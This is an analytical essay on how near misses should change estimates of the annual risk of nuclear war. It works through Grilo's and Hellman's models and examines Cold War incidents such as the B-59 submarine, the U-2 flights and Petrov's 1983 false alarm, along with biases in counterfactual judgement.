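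Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, finds near misses alarming. He compares each year since 1955 to the toss of a coin that comes up heads if there is a nuclear war. All 66 tosses he counts came up tails, but he argues that we should also look at how the coin landed. A coin that sometimes teetered on its edge before landing on tails is probably less heavily weighted towards tails than one that dropped flat every time, and he thinks this coin clearly teetered in 1962. Hellman wants to settle a disagreement between two former US defence secretaries: James Schlesinger, who expected the country to rely on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", and Robert McNamara, who thought that this would eventually destroy nations.

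Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, draws a more reassuring lesson. He imagines 20 years that each carried a serious risk of catastrophe and ended without one. All 20 would end well about one time in a million if the chance of catastrophe in each year was 50%, and about 36% of the time if it was 5%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by about 375,000 to 1, which is the drunk driver's 1.9 raised to the 20th power. Grilo calls a long list of near misses without a catastrophe "paradoxical", because if they had really been so near, one of them would probably have ended in catastrophe long before the twentieth.

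### How often, and how dangerous

Both men can be right, because the annual risk is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{annual risk} = r \times q$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a year brings a dangerous situation, and $q$ is the chance that the situation ends in disaster. Suppose the drunk driver's friend learns that he drifts across the centre line every night and has always got home safely. She should raise $r$, because he drifts far more often than she knew, and lower $q$, because drifting is evidently less likely to kill him than she feared.

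Grilo estimates both quantities with the rule of succession, an old rule for judging a probability from a short record. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the rule puts its chance next time at $(s+1)/(n+2)$. An observer gets the same answer by starting from the Beta(1, 1) prior. For a record of $T$ years, of which $N$ were dangerous and none disastrous, this gives

$$r = \frac{1+N}{2+T} \qquad q = \frac{1}{2+N}$$

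The table applies these formulas to the 81 years since the last nuclear attack.

| Dangerous years in 81 | $r$ | $q$ | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 14% | 1.03% |
| 20 | 25% | 4.5% | 1.15% |
| 81 | 99% | 1.2% | 1.19% |

When the number of dangerous years rises from 0 to 20, $q$ falls by a factor of 11 but $r$ rises by a factor of 21, so the annual risk nearly doubles. Grilo says this himself, and his claim that near misses are reassuring is only about $q$.

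The model's results are even consistent with Hellman's coin example. Without any information about near misses, the Beta(1, 1) prior gave an annual risk of 1.2% after 81 years. A history without any dangerous years halves that estimate, just as a coin that always fell flat should be reassuring. With more near misses, the figures in the last column rise towards 1.2% but never exceed it.

The formulas are correct for someone who starts from these priors. She can multiply the two averages because the number of dangerous years tells her only about $r$, and the way they ended tells her only about $q$. But Grilo makes a mistake when he generalises to other priors. He says that going from no near misses to an unlimited number multiplies the annual risk by the reciprocal of the starting value of $r$, when it should be the reciprocal of the starting value of $q$. The mistake makes no difference if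 both start at one half, as in the table. It matters to someone who began by thinking that a dangerous year had only a 5% chance of ending in disaster. She would replace the 2 in the formula for $q$ with 20, and her estimate of the annual risk would be 0.06% after a record with no dangerous years and 0.63%, about ten times as high, after a record with 20.

### Incidents of different kinds

The odds of 375,000 to 1 count against the claim that all 20 situations were even bets, but hardly anyone makes that claim. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) lists eleven other Cold War incidents, from the Bay of Pigs invasion to a 1983 NATO exercise, and judges that none was as dangerous as the Cuban crisis.

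Suppose that 2 of the 20 situations had a 1 in 3 chance of ending in war and the other 18 had a 1 in 1,000 chance. All 20 would then end peacefully about 44% of the time, so the clean record would not be surprising. The average chance of war would be about 3.4%, close to Grilo's lower figure. But the next severe crisis would still have a 1 in 3 chance of ending in war, and the peaceful outcomes of the 18 low-risk situations would not be evidence against that.

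Grilo's formulas also give different answers depending on how people sort the incidents. If all 20 dangerous years are in one category, the formulas give an annual risk of 1.15%. Putting the Cuban crisis in its own category raises the total to 1.95% (0.80% for the crisis and 1.15% for the other 19 years), even though the historical evidence is the same. The total rises because each category has its own starting assumption that half of all dangerous situations end in disaster. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

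Counting years, though, avoids the mistake of treating related incidents as independent trials. On 27 October 1962 alone, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. The same few leaders were trying to avoid war in all three incidents, so they can't be counted as three independent escapes.

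### Evidence about what would have happened next

In Grilo's formula, $q$ depends only on how past incidents ended. Investigators often know more, because they can work out what else would have had to go wrong.

Hellman illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had never had a fatal crash before July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Although the full sequence was new, its first steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have used fuel leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire, then adjusted the estimate for Concorde's airflow and ignition sources. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have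 led to the fleet being grounded in time.

Grilo's inference would have been correct here too. Each safe landing after a burst tyre was evidence that burst tyres seldom cause crashes, and they seldom did. But Concorde burst so many tyres that even a small chance of a crash each time made the total risk too high.

How far good outcomes should lower $q$ depends on how much an observer already knew about it. Suppose two observers start with $q$ at 10%. One is guessing and gives that figure the weight of 10 imagined incidents. The other has studied every step of the mechanism and gives it the weight of 1,000. They use the same formula as before for $r$.

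| Basis for the 10% | Annual risk with no dangerous years in 81 | Annual risk with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | 0.12% | 0.84% |
| Detailed study | 0.12% | 2.5% |

Near misses should worry both observers, but the one who has studied the mechanism reaches an estimate about three times as high as the other's, because 20 good outcomes hardly change that observer's $q$.

Such knowledge still has to fit the record. If an expert says that the mechanism gave each of 20 crises an independent one in three chance of war, that analysis implies a chance of about 1 in 3,300 that all of them would end peacefully. If they all did, that is a strong reason to doubt the analysis, however detailed it is.

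Near misses can also show how an accident could happen. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes reports that skilled pilots sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme run by NASA. The pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were keeping the prescribed distance. All of them recovered, so the outcomes alone would not have revealed the problem, but the analysts who read the reports saw that the prescribed distance was too short. Their warning did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, and nobody acted until such turbulence had caused several accidents.

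Engineers have formal methods for using near misses as evidence. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from near misses. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) proposes a Bayesian method for major accidents, which are too rare for ordinary statistics.

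All of this assumes that disasters begin in the same way as near misses. Woodier, in a doctoral thesis on patient safety, notes that safety writers often rely on this assumption, although nobody has confirmed it for the different kinds of near miss in medicine. Incidents in complex modern systems can have many causes and arise without apparent warning. If nuclear war is most likely to start in a way that has never produced a false alarm or a standoff, even a complete list of near misses would leave out most of the danger.

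### Who counts the near misses

The number of near misses on record depends on who reports them and why. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to the Aviation Safety Reporting System gets limited protection, and the FAA will not suspend his licence for it. If he instead reports a near collision to the FAA's own Near Midair Collision Reporting System, the FAA can use his report against him. When incentives like these change, the number of reports changes too, even if flying is as safe as before. Tamuz concludes that counts of voluntary reports are an unreliable guide to safety. Computers that detect when two aircraft come too close give better counts but less information about the causes.

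Definitions also affect the count. Tamuz gives an example of defining a danger away, in which air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error.

Governments have much stronger reasons than pilots to keep quiet about near misses. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, notes that perhaps the most serious incident of the Cuban missile crisis became public only in 2002. A Soviet submarine captain who believed he was under attack had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another senior officer talked him out of it. Scouras presumes there were other close calls that the public still doesn't know about.

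The distribution of known cases by country supports him. A reader commenting on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* found that, of ten close calls, six mainly concerned the United States, three the Soviet Union or Russia, and one both. None concerned China, France, Israel, India, North Korea, Pakistan or the United Kingdom. The superpowers had far more weapons, which explains some of the difference. But the United States also releases more of its documents, and the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that even the American incidents he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

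Other lists are much longer. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (edited by Scouras), Andrew Bennett identifies 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation, and 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. Hellman's 11 Cold War incidents include a war game and the assassination of President Kennedy, which other authors might not call near misses.

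Whether the count matters depends on how an observer arrives at $q$. Suppose that better reporting doubles the number of dangerous years on record from 20 to 40, although the world is no more dangerous. With Grilo's formulas the annual risk rises only from 1.15% to 1.18%, because $r$ nearly doubles while $q$ nearly halves. But an observer who has fixed $q$ at 5% will see her estimate rise from 1.3% to 2.5%. Before accepting the increase, she should check whether the new incidents were as dangerous as the old ones, because a scheme that encourages reporting will mostly bring in milder incidents, for which 5% is too high. Those who learned of the torpedo in 2002, by contrast, learned that a crisis they already knew about had been more dangerous than they thought.

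### Hellman's multiplication

In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war using the same kind of analysis as in the Concorde example. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a handout for his students, explains the calculation. To keep it manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He multiplied the frequency of events that could start such a crisis by the chance of each later step toward war.

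| Step | Hellman's figure | Annual risk of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| The event leads to a major crisis | one in three | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, which gives the one in three. Over a lifetime of 78 years, the chance of nuclear war comes to between 1.5% and about one in three. Hellman regards this as a lower bound, since a nuclear war could also start somewhere else.

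Splitting the early part of the sequence into two steps adds no information. Three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. If Hellman had found ten such events and the same one crisis, the frequency of events would be 20% a year, the chance of a crisis one in ten, and their product still 2% a year. Grilo's formulas behave similarly once $N$ is large. Hellman now prefers to estimate the frequency of major crises directly, because a calculation with fewer parts leaves less room for error and unconscious bias.

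Near misses therefore affect Hellman's estimate mainly through his judgement of how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Participants' statements supported anything from 1% to 50%. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 10% because McGeorge Bundy and Douglas Dillon, the two advisers who saw little danger, did not know about the torpedoes or the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a good reason to think their figures were too low. But Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either, so his estimate of between one in three and even can't have taken into account the evidence that Hellman finds most persuasive.

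Hellman's figures for particular incidents are weaker still. He suggests that the submarine had about a 25% chance of using its torpedo, since one of the two officers wanted to. He uses similar reasoning for a confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American general's order because he feared a war with Russia. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so as a rough first estimate Hellman puts the chance that another officer would have obeyed at 50%. This reasoning gives a high figure to any incident in which one officer stops another, and those are the incidents that people remember. In the submarine's case, Scouras adds that Soviet procedure required three senior officers to agree.

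Scouras also makes the main criticism of the whole approach. He reviews the published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, including Hellman's, and calls them all "of questionable validity" because they rest on either intuition or very simple analyses. In Hellman's table, the two steps that have never happened widen the range by a factor of 25. The steps for which he had data are also uncertain. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, one crisis in three events gives a 90% range of roughly 10% to 75% for the chance that an event leads to a crisis.

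Hellman hopes that a careful survey of experts could supply the missing figures. Scouras supports such surveys but describes one that went badly. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with an average of 29%. Scouras criticises the survey for not recording the experts' reasoning or how sure they were. Better interviews might reduce the spread, but the experts would still be judging steps that nobody has observed.

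Hellman has accepted part of this criticism. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), he credits Scouras with persuading him that an estimate to the nearest power of ten, about 1% a year, is more appropriate for now. He also reports that the vast majority of about 1,000 people he informally polled agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they were judging from the same decades without nuclear war and the same famous crisis.

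Hellman has since raised his estimate for the period of the war in Ukraine. In his 2022 report he compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette with the world about once every fifteen years, and the wartime risk to playing it every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the wartime risk is about 17% a year. The first three years of the war passed without a nuclear war. The chance of that was 58% on his higher figure and 97% if the risk had stayed at 1% a year. The good outcome favours the lower figure by only 1.7 to 1, so it is little reason to abandon Hellman's estimate and only slight support for doubting it.

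Specialists who study the incidents one by one also reach opposite conclusions. Tertrais finds that those in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, concludes from declassified documents and testimony that the world has been lucky. The number of peaceful endings does little to settle this disagreement. If all 49 of Tertrais's cases were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, they would all end peacefully 95% of the time. If three of them each had a one in three chance and the rest had none, they would all end peacefully 30% of the time. The clean record favours the first scenario by only about 3 to 1, and good evidence about a single night in 1962 or 1983 could easily outweigh that.

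## How to judge whether an outcome depended on chance

When historians say what would have happened on a single night in 1962 or 1983 if somebody had acted differently, they are imagining a rerun of that night. Two historians can agree about every document and still disagree about the danger because they have imagined different reruns. Anyone who says that an outcome depended on chance therefore has to specify when the reruns start, what may differ between them, and which results count as the same outcome.

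The answer can change a lot depending on when the reruns start. If the reruns of the drunk man's drive start when he turns the key, he may crash in 5 out of 100. If they start when he has already drifted in front of the van, he may crash in 60. If they start that afternoon, before he has decided whether to drink, he may crash in only one. These figures don't conflict, because the risk at an earlier moment is the average of the risks in all the situations that could follow, weighted by how likely each situation was.

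The table applies this rule to the Cuban missile crisis. All the figures are invented, and they refer to a nuclear war beginning before the end of 1962.

| Reruns start | What is still open | Risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| October 1961 | Whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sends missiles to Cuba | 10% |
| 16 October 1962 | Whether Kennedy, who has just learned of them, attacks or blockades | 22% |
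| 22 October | How both sides behave during the blockade | 10% |
| 27 October | How that day's incidents end, and whether Khrushchev gives way | 18% |
| Evening of 28 October | Whether the settlement falls apart | 1% |

The 22% is based on an assumed 70% chance that Kennedy would choose a blockade, with a 10% risk of nuclear war, and a 30% chance that he would choose an attack, with a 50% risk. The 10% for October 1961 is based on the assumption that the missile crisis happens in only 40% of the reruns, and that the rest carry a 2% risk of nuclear war from other causes. On these figures, war is more likely in reruns from 27 October 1962 than in reruns from a year earlier. A historian who thinks that both leaders had privately decided to compromise by 27 October would reverse that order. She might put the risk from that day at 3% and still accept 10% from a year earlier, when Kennedy might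 yet have chosen to attack.

Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews the main explanations of why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, including defending the island, narrowing the American lead in missiles and winning a badly needed success. He finds that no single motive was strong enough to explain the decision on its own. If several had to coincide, many reruns from the earlier starting point, October 1961, would contain no missile crisis. But Morgan also describes pressures that would have remained, such as the hostility between the United States and Cuba and each leader's fear of looking weak, so some of those reruns would have had a different crisis. Hellman notes that American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in October 1961.

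The definition of prior risk also means that reruns may differ only in what was still open at the starting moment. Anything already settled by then, such as the weapons, the standing orders and the leaders' characters, stays fixed. Someone who starts the reruns on 27 October can change the weather or how a tired officer reacts, but can't replace Kennedy with a more aggressive president.

The more broadly an outcome is defined, the less it seems to depend on chance. In imagined reruns of the Cuban missile crisis, more end without a nuclear war than end without anyone firing a nuclear weapon, and fewer still end with the exact bargain Kennedy and Khrushchev struck. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Those terms could easily have been different even if peace was secure.

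### Close is not the same as probable

People who say that a disaster "nearly happened" may mean that a small change would have caused it, or that it was probable. Someone whose lottery ticket is one digit away from the jackpot nearly won in the first sense, but their chance of winning was one in many millions.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls an event lucky if it happened but would not have happened in many of the nearest possible worlds, meaning the ways things could have gone that differ least from the way they went. He extends the idea to risk by imagining two bombs, each with odds of fourteen million to one against exploding. One goes off if a particular set of numbers comes up in the national lottery. The other goes off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by a huge margin, a very weak football team heavily beats the best one, and the Queen says a sentence in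 Polish during a speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb the greater risk, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

One objection is that the two bombs carry the same prior risk. If there were fourteen million of each kind, we should expect about one of each to explode, so someone deciding which bomb to defuse first would have no reason to prefer either.

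The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against the account of luck itself. In her example, a woman buries treasure at the one spot on an island where roses can grow. A man later digs there because he is determined to plant a rose bush, and he finds the treasure. Neither was likely to choose another place, so he would have found it in nearly every rerun, yet most people would call him lucky. This is another reason to ask how large the risk was beforehand instead of arguing over the word "luck".

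How close we came to a disaster can be a clue to how probable it was, but we also need to know how often changes large enough to cause it occur. A sure-footed walker 20 centimetres from a cliff edge may be safer than a man staggering two metres from it, if the walker never stumbles as far as 20 centimetres. Similarly, if a war was averted by a few seconds, we know that the margin was small, but not how often the timing would have differed enough to start the war.

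### What the estimates of 1962 were about

Bundy estimated the risk at 1 in 100, and Kennedy put it between one in three and even. C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", while Robert McNamara recalled fearing that he might not live to see another Saturday night.

The four men were not all estimating the same outcome. According to the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy meant the odds of war, whereas Dillon meant a nuclear exchange. If Kennedy put the chance of war at 40%, and one such war in ten would have become nuclear, his estimate implies a 4% risk of nuclear war, only four times Bundy's figure. If half would have become nuclear, it implies 20%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what would have followed an American attack on Cuba.

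Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, gives reasons to expect that an American invasion of Cuba would have led to the use of nuclear weapons. The American plan called for six days of bombing, followed by an invasion with more than 90,000 soldiers. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 men in Cuba, many more than the CIA believed, and some of them had battlefield nuclear weapons ready to use. The Americans were so superior in conventional weapons that they had little need for nuclear ones there, but Soviet troops facing defeat would have had much more reason to use theirs.

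Glaeser also thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered the invasion if Khrushchev hadn't backed down. Both American parties competed to look tough on communism, and accepting the missiles would have badly damaged Kennedy politically. If Glaeser is right, this was the most dangerous part of the crisis, though a lone officer refusing to fire makes a more exciting story. The invasion could have happened without any freak accident if Moscow had refused to back down and the plan had gone ahead.

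But his own evidence gives some reason for doubt. He reports that Kennedy saw how hard it would be to explain an invasion once Khrushchev had publicly offered to exchange the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy also chose the blockade when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his most senior military advisers, wanted an attack. He had twice looked for a way to avoid an invasion and might well have found another. Hellman's estimate that a crisis like this had more than a 10% risk of full-scale nuclear war seems possible to me, but it depends on a decision that Kennedy never had to make.

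### The spy planes

Two American U-2 spy planes got into trouble on 27 October. One had left Alaska to sample the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. A bright aurora kept the pilot from navigating by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace (Wright 2015, *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Soviet fighters chased him, and American fighters carrying nuclear anti-aircraft missiles took off to protect him. Because US forces were on higher alert, the American fighter pilots could decide for themselves whether to fire.

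If that morning could be rerun many times, the aurora would often be fainter and the pilot would find his way home. In other reruns he would stray again and the fighters would meet. Even then, a war would have required the American pilots to fire instead of escorting him back, and Moscow to answer a nuclear explosion in the air with something much larger. It could also have started without anyone firing at the fighters' meeting, because Soviet commanders might have taken the U-2 for a scout sent ahead of the bombers. Khrushchev raised this possibility in a complaint to Kennedy the next day. He had seen the danger and had not ordered an attack, which is modest evidence that the final check would have held.

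The aurora was a matter of chance, but the flight was one of the routine sampling missions, which nobody had cancelled when the crisis began. Almost every rerun from that morning would therefore include a flight towards the Pole. Changing the schedule would have reduced the risk every night, with or without an aurora. McNamara grounded further flights after the incident.

A Soviet missile shot down the other U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. The Soviet commander on the island had told his officers not to fire without his explicit approval. According to Glaeser, he fell ill and they couldn't reach him, so his deputies gave the order. The deputies were expecting an invasion and had learned in training that bombers follow reconnaissance planes. Kennedy's military advisers urged him to bomb at least the site that had fired, but he refused.

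We learn more about the safeguards from this incident than from the flight from Alaska. One check failed, so the next one had to work, and it did. When the first person who can prevent a disaster does so, we don't learn whether the later checks would have worked.

Wright gives another example from the following morning, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon just as they were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. They should have been warned about the satellite, but the office responsible was busy with the crisis, and the other radars that might have corrected the mistake were not working. The alarm ended when the expected explosion didn't occur. Two of these failures had ordinary causes, and the crisis itself produced one of them, so the coincidence was less unlikely than it looks. Multiplying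 the chances of the separate failures as if they were independent would underestimate how often they happen together.

### The submarine B-59

The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, weak explosives meant as a signal to surface. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat and crew members were fainting in the heat. The Americans had told Moscow what the signal meant only a few days earlier, and Glaeser thinks it very unlikely that the commanders ever learned this.

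In Wright's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire the torpedo while B-59 was still underwater. A second officer agreed and provided his half of the key. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine group who happened to be on board, overruled them.

The National Security Archive (2022), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, gives a different account, based largely on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. By this account, the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low overhead, shone searchlights and fired their cannon close to the boat. Savitsky thought war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans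 were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The witnesses are not ideal. Ketov was on a different boat, and the others who say Savitsky called for the torpedo didn't see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he disliked the publicity and in 1997 played down his own role and the danger. In a press report held by the National Security Archive, he says the captain was so dazzled that he "physically could not give any orders". But Arkhipov also said the captain might have dived by instinct, and that once under water, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been aiming at them.

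These differences affect which safeguards remained. If Wright is correct, Arkhipov was the last check on board, because the other two men had already agreed. If the Archive's account is correct, Savitsky still had to get below, repeat his order and have the crew prepare the torpedo, and he might have calmed down in the meantime. But a dive would also have made things worse, because the crew could no longer have seen that the Americans were only signalling. A small change, such as a clear stairway, could have removed one obstacle, but several others may have remained.

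The chance that Arkhipov was on B-59 depends on when the reruns start. If they start on the evening of 27 October, he is always aboard. If they start before the submarines left on 1 October, and he was equally likely to sail on any of the four, he is on another submarine in three reruns out of four. But those reruns also have different captains, weather and encounters with American ships, so we can't assume that B-59 ends up in the same situation without him.

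Even firing the torpedo would not have made nuclear war certain. McNamara later said that nobody should believe American forces would have suffered a nuclear attack without responding with nuclear weapons. But Kennedy would have made that decision, and that same day he had declined to retaliate for the death of a pilot. The table shows how much the answer depends on these later steps. Both sets of figures are invented and assume that Arkhipov was not on the tower.

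| Step | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 fires its torpedo | 30% | 10% |
| The United States answers with nuclear weapons | 50% | 20% |
| The exchange becomes a general nuclear war | 50% | 20% |
| All three happen | 7.5% | 0.4% |

If the table's range is roughly right, Arkhipov probably did not literally "save the world", because the world would have avoided general nuclear war without him in more than nine reruns out of ten. But even 0.4% is a terrible risk for a single evening, and he deserves great credit for removing it.

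### The checks above Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov noticed that there were only five and that the system couldn't detect the trails they should have left, according to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016). He reported a false alarm. The columnist Ross Douthat writes that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

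Chance affected this incident in at least two ways. The colleague whom Petrov replaced that night might have passed the alarm on. The number of apparent launches also depended on how the light fell. If the fault had shown fifty missiles instead of five, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubting the alarm. The faulty system was a fixed condition, because a false alarm was likely sooner or later as long as the satellites could register sunlight as missiles.

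If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have noticed the same oddities. Ground-based radars would have shown nothing, because no missiles were coming. To order a launch, the Soviet leaders would have had to rely on five detections from a new system. This suggests that they would probably have waited. But they had only minutes, and relations with the United States were extremely bad. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people, including an American congressman.

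Suppose that an officer in Petrov's chair would have reported an attack in half the reruns, that his superiors would have endorsed half of those reports, and that the leaders would have launched after 5% of the endorsed reports. The risk that night was then 1.25%, which is more than Hellman's estimate for an average year. If the leaders would have launched after only one in a thousand endorsed reports, the risk was 0.025%. We can't tell from Petrov's behaviour which figure is better. To estimate the chance that the leaders would have launched, historians would need evidence about the orders the leaders had approved, how they reacted in exercises and what they did with other false alarms.

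### What the sceptics dispute

Tertrais credits the peaceful record to prudence rather than luck, and others have also questioned how great the danger was. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, concedes that Kennedy may have overestimated the chance of war, but finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation while believing war was that likely. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

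*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report that Pelopidas helped to write, concludes that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. Tertrais also thinks that people made good decisions. The two sides disagree about whether the next person in the same position would have made them too.

If nearly every trained officer would have doubted Petrov's alarm, his good judgement was a safeguard, and peace that night depended little on chance. If only one officer in three would have doubted it, peace depended heavily on who was on duty. A government could investigate this by putting many officers through the same realistic simulation without telling them that the alarm was false. The result would be imperfect, because people who suspect an exercise may behave differently, but it would be more informative than praise for the one officer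 who was there.

Not everyone acted prudently in 1962. The deputies in Cuba fired without the approval they needed. If the Archive's account is right, Savitsky called for his nuclear torpedo. According to another story, which is disputed, American missile crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa received a mistaken order to launch 32 nuclear missiles on 28 October. In Wright's telling, at least one launch commander was preparing to obey before Captain William Bassett stopped everyone and asked for confirmation. Tertrais could answer that somebody higher up or nearby prevented the worst each time. That is a good argument for having several checks, but it is not evidence that each check was reliable.

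Several checks also help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose two officers each mistake one false alarm in ten for a real attack. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about one false alarm in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, because they have had the same training and fear the same attack, both are wrong about one in ten. Counting the people between an alarm and a launch therefore overstates the protection they provide unless they have different reasons for doubt.

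Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety*, his study of accidents in the American nuclear forces, that safety systems deserve little of the credit for preventing war in 1962. He credits individual common sense, luck and people outside the organisation, such as cautious Soviet fighter pilots. This distinction is useful because an organisation can rely on a check it has designed and tested, but not on an enemy pilot's self-restraint. Still, that restraint may be dependable, since a Soviet pilot had as much reason as an American one to avoid starting a nuclear war.

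Doubts about whether retrospective odds mean anything apply to the sceptics' judgements too. When Tertrais calls an incident "very distant" from disaster, he is judging what would have happened in reruns that nobody can observe. Historians who disagree can still make progress on the separate steps. For example, a document showing whether Savitsky needed another officer's consent should lower everyone's estimate of the risk if he did and raise it if he didn't.

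### How telling the story changes the odds

Experts may also misjudge reruns because of what they already believe. Tetlock (1998) found that experts tended to reject close-call scenarios that would undermine their preferred explanation of the past. He called this the "I-was-not-almost-wrong" defence. They were more willing to accept close calls that could excuse a failed forecast. For example, someone who predicted a war that nearly happened can claim to have been almost right. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple explanations and definite answers.

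The defence of Bertrand Russell as "almost right" about nuclear war fits this pattern, and so does an optimist's dismissal of every close call because deterrence works. Either may be right, but we should want evidence about an incident that doesn't depend on the theory it is supposed to support.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, report experiments on what happens when experts think harder about alternative outcomes. In one, they asked experts on the Cuban missile crisis to estimate, at successive points in the crisis, the probability of any peaceful ending and the probability of all more violent endings combined. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and the experts' answers added up to only slightly more.

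They also had experts divide the violent endings into six kinds, according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and whether it involved only conventional weapons, nuclear weapons used by one side, or nuclear weapons used by both. These six kinds cover exactly the same events as "all the more violent endings", so their probabilities should add up to the same figure. They added up to much more, and adding the probability of peace brought the total to well over 100%.

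For example, suppose an expert gives peace a probability of 80% and all the violent endings a combined 20%. When someone then asks her about the six kinds of violent ending one at a time, she finds each conceivable and gives each 6%. The violent endings now add up to 36%, which brings the total with peace to 116%. Her estimate for violence rose because she pictured more ways for events to go wrong and each seemed to deserve a few per cent, although she had learned nothing new about 1962.

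Books about close calls have much the same effect. A writer who describes the heat in the submarine, the searchlights and the blocked stairway makes war easier to imagine, and readers may raise their estimate of its probability more than the facts justify. Optimists can likewise make peace seem more probable by listing the ways it might have survived: the torpedo misfires, the captain calms down, Kennedy waits, Khrushchev apologises. Anyone who describes only the ways one outcome could happen is likely to overestimate its probability.

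Experts can also go wrong by never spelling out the alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow found that those most committed to a covering law, a general rule meant to explain many events, were more likely to deny that history could easily have gone differently. Many experts surprised themselves when the researchers encouraged them to imagine specific what-if scenarios. Someone judging whether an invasion of Cuba would have escalated may consider only whether the leaders wanted nuclear war, and overlook the officers defending the beaches, who already had nuclear weapons.

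A sensible procedure is to describe the peaceful and violent endings in equal detail and then make all the probabilities add up to 100%. If the expert in the example scales her figures down, the violent endings get 36/116, or about 31%. That is not necessarily better than her original 20%, but the gap shows how much her estimate depends on how the question is asked. She would be wise to state a range that includes both.

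### How fragile is history?

Whether a particular peace was fragile depends partly on how easily small accidents change history. *How fragile was history* makes a strong case that they change a great deal. Any of about 100 million genetically different sperm might fertilise an egg, so delaying conception by even a minute would probably produce a different child. That child would affect when other people met and had children, and the differences would spread. The essay suggests that if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the next morning to conceive, perhaps none of us would exist.

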